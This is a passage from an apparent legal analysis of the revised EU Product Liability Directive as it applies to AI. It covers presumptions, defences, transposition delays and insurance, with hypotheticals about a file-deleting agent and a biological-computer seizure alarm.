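A substantial modification also makes a product legally new. If an AI system is substantially modified through continuous learning, the preamble treats it as entering the market again when the change occurs. The ten-year period for bringing claims then restarts, and a product sold before December 2026 could come under the new rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that any substantial modification or update might have this effect. A routine security fix probably would not,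 because the preamble leaves the ten-year period unchanged for updates that are not substantial. But when an agent's behaviour drifts slowly, it is as hard to tell when a substantial modification occurred under the Directive as it is under the AI Act.

The rules would also have changed the Tesla case. The preamble treats a user's lack of concentration as foreseeable, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If a European court found Autopilot defective, Tesla would owe the bystanders full compensation, because a third party's fault does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Tesla could try to recover part of the money from McGee under national law. If McGee had been hurt, his claim could be reduced or refused because of his fault. The Directive provides only for compensation, not punitive damages, and national law determines the amount.

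### Evidence, presumptions and defences

Someone injured by an AI system rarely has its logs or test results. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, if disclosure is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, and the court must be able to protect trade secrets.

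The court presumes that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The company does not disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, such as a rule that it must keep logs.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

The law also presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage, depending on which is too hard to prove, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

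If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can seek contributions from the others. A small software firm can protect itself with a contract in which the company using its component agrees not to seek a contribution from it. No contract can reduce what the companies owe the injured person.

A company can avoid liability by proving, for example, that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or that compliance with the law caused the defect. A component maker can also avoid it by proving that the design of the larger product was at fault. The "development risk" defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Because software makers often keep control of their products through updates, that knowledge can include what was learned after the sale.

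### Most countries are late

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress.

Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which was published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's justice ministry had published a draft, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The delays matter because an EU directive does not generally create duties between private parties on its own. Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law, although judges should interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

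National laws will also differ somewhat, although the Directive is meant to make them uniform. Finland does not allow the development risk defence at all. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits that wording.

### An agent that deletes a client's photographs

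Suppose a photo studio stores family pictures for private clients. It uses an agent to move old files to cheaper storage and delete the originals. Before deleting anything, the agent queries another company's backup tool to check that the copy is complete. The tool wrongly reports that it is, and the agent deletes a client's pictures. A specialist charges the client €3,000 to recover them.

| Whom she could sue | On what grounds | Its likely reply |
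|---|---|---|
| The agent's vendor | It made the agent and is liable for defective components within its control | The studio connected the backup tool without its consent |
| The backup company | Its defective component made the agent defective | The agent should not have relied on a single reply |
| The language model's developer | The model is a component | The model responded reasonably to a wrong message |
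| The studio | Contract or negligence under national law, since it only used the agent | It followed the vendor's instructions |

If the vendor built in the backup tool, the vendor's argument fails. Even if the studio added the tool, the vendor may still be liable, because it should have expected that customers would connect such tools and that some would give wrong answers. An agent that permanently deletes files based on one message, without first keeping them for 30 days or asking a person, could be defective in itself.

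The backup company could also argue that its reply was only information, which is not a product. That argument seems weak, because the tool's job was to check the copy. Freshfields' *Digital services in the scope of the new Product Liability Directive* distinguishes a digital service from software by the service's continuous or regular transmission of data. A tool that checks every file before deletion could fit that description.

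The larger uncertainty is whether the Directive covers the pictures at all. It compensates people for lost data only if the data are "not used for professional purposes", and the preamble excludes data used even partly for such purposes. The client's pictures are private, but the studio stores them as part of its business. The sensible reading is that her use matters rather than the studio's, since the Directive exists to protect private individuals. If the client were a shop and the agent had deleted its sales records, the shop could not claim compensation under the Directive, however badly the agent was designed. It would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

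### A rented biological computer whose cells degrade

Suppose a company sells patients an epilepsy alarm that sends their brain signals to a biological computer. The company rents the computer through the cloud, and the computer decides when to call for help. Its neurons pass every test when new but deteriorate after four months. The computer misses a seizure, and a patient falls and breaks a hip.

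The patient could sue the alarm company as manufacturer of the whole product and the rental company as manufacturer of a component. The Directive covers the patient's personal injury. The rental company might argue that living cells are not a product, but the Directive covers "all movables" and makes no exception for living material. It might also argue that it supplies a service, which the Directive does not cover on its own. But the alarm cannot work without this service, so the service probably counts as a related service and therefore as a component.

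Its best argument is that the neurons were healthy when the rental began. That defence might work for a company that sold the machine, because cell decay is neither a software fault nor a missing software update. It is much weaker for a company that keeps the cells in its own building and supplies their output every day, because a manufacturer remains responsible for related services within its control. Because such neurons last six months at most, the patient can also argue that an alarm that gives no warning when they fail was defective from the first day.

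Proof would be difficult because the cells may be dead by the time an expert examines the machine. A court can treat an ordinary product as defective because others from the same production series were. But each culture of neurons is wired differently, so it is unclear whether two cultures belong to the same series. Regular records of how the neurons responded to standard signals would help both sides.

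The development risk defence might also be available in some countries and not others. Germany does not allow it for products of genetic engineering, and a court would have to decide whether those products include neurons grown from reprogrammed blood cells.

### How much liability can make up for

There is a good case that liability closes gaps left by regulation. The Directive has no compute threshold and no list of high-risk uses, so a company cannot avoid it by staying just below a limit or describing its product as a simple assistant. A court can consider the tools customers foreseeably add and how tired or distracted people use a product, which a test of the model alone would miss. The vendor of an agent also knows far more than a regulator about what might go wrong, and liability gives the vendor a reason to use that knowledge.

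Liability works best for harm that people notice. Everyone knew that a Tesla had hit the Tahoe, and the verdict still took more than six years and two expert witnesses. A patient whose doctor accepted bad advice from a program may never learn that a program was involved. The EU's disclosure rules do not help such a patient, because a court orders disclosure only after someone has brought a plausible claim.

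A company also cannot pay more than it has. If L is the harm and A is everything the company can pay, including its insurance, the victims receive at most the smaller of the two:

min(L, A)

Suppose a start-up with €20 million has a 1% chance each year of causing €500 million of harm. The expected harm is €5 million a year, but the start-up expects to pay only €200,000 because it can't pay more than it has. A safeguard that removes the risk for €1 million a year would be well worth it for the public, but the start-up would lose money by adopting it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is most serious for the largest harms, such as an epidemic that began with a chatbot's advice.

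Insurance can increase A, but the Directive does not require companies to buy it. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release for German insurance brokers, warns that existing policies may leave gaps under the new law. Brokers have an interest in selling cover, but the warning is plausible for a software company that had never counted as a manufacturer. EU countries may, but need not, compensate the victims of insolvent companies from a public or industry fund.

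Product law also does not cover many of the harms in this area. The Directive excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss by themselves. A borrower refused a loan because of a wrong score has no claim under it, and a European job applicant with a complaint like Derek Mobley's against Workday would also have to use other laws. Harm from the unreleased models that reached other companies' systems in 2026 would probably be excluded too, because the Directive compensates only natural persons and a developer can argue that it never put the model on the market or into service.

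In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some of these cases. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to show fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025, according to Lexis+, so people who suffer discrimination or financial loss must rely on national law and the EU's rules on data protection and equal treatment.

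Lawmakers could cover some of the uncompensated harm by requiring insurance for agents that can cause serious damage, as most countries do for cars. Before setting a premium, an insurer would have to examine the whole system, including which tools the agent can use and who approves its actions. But no insurer would cover a loss large enough to bankrupt it, so the worst risks would still need rules that apply before anyone is hurt.
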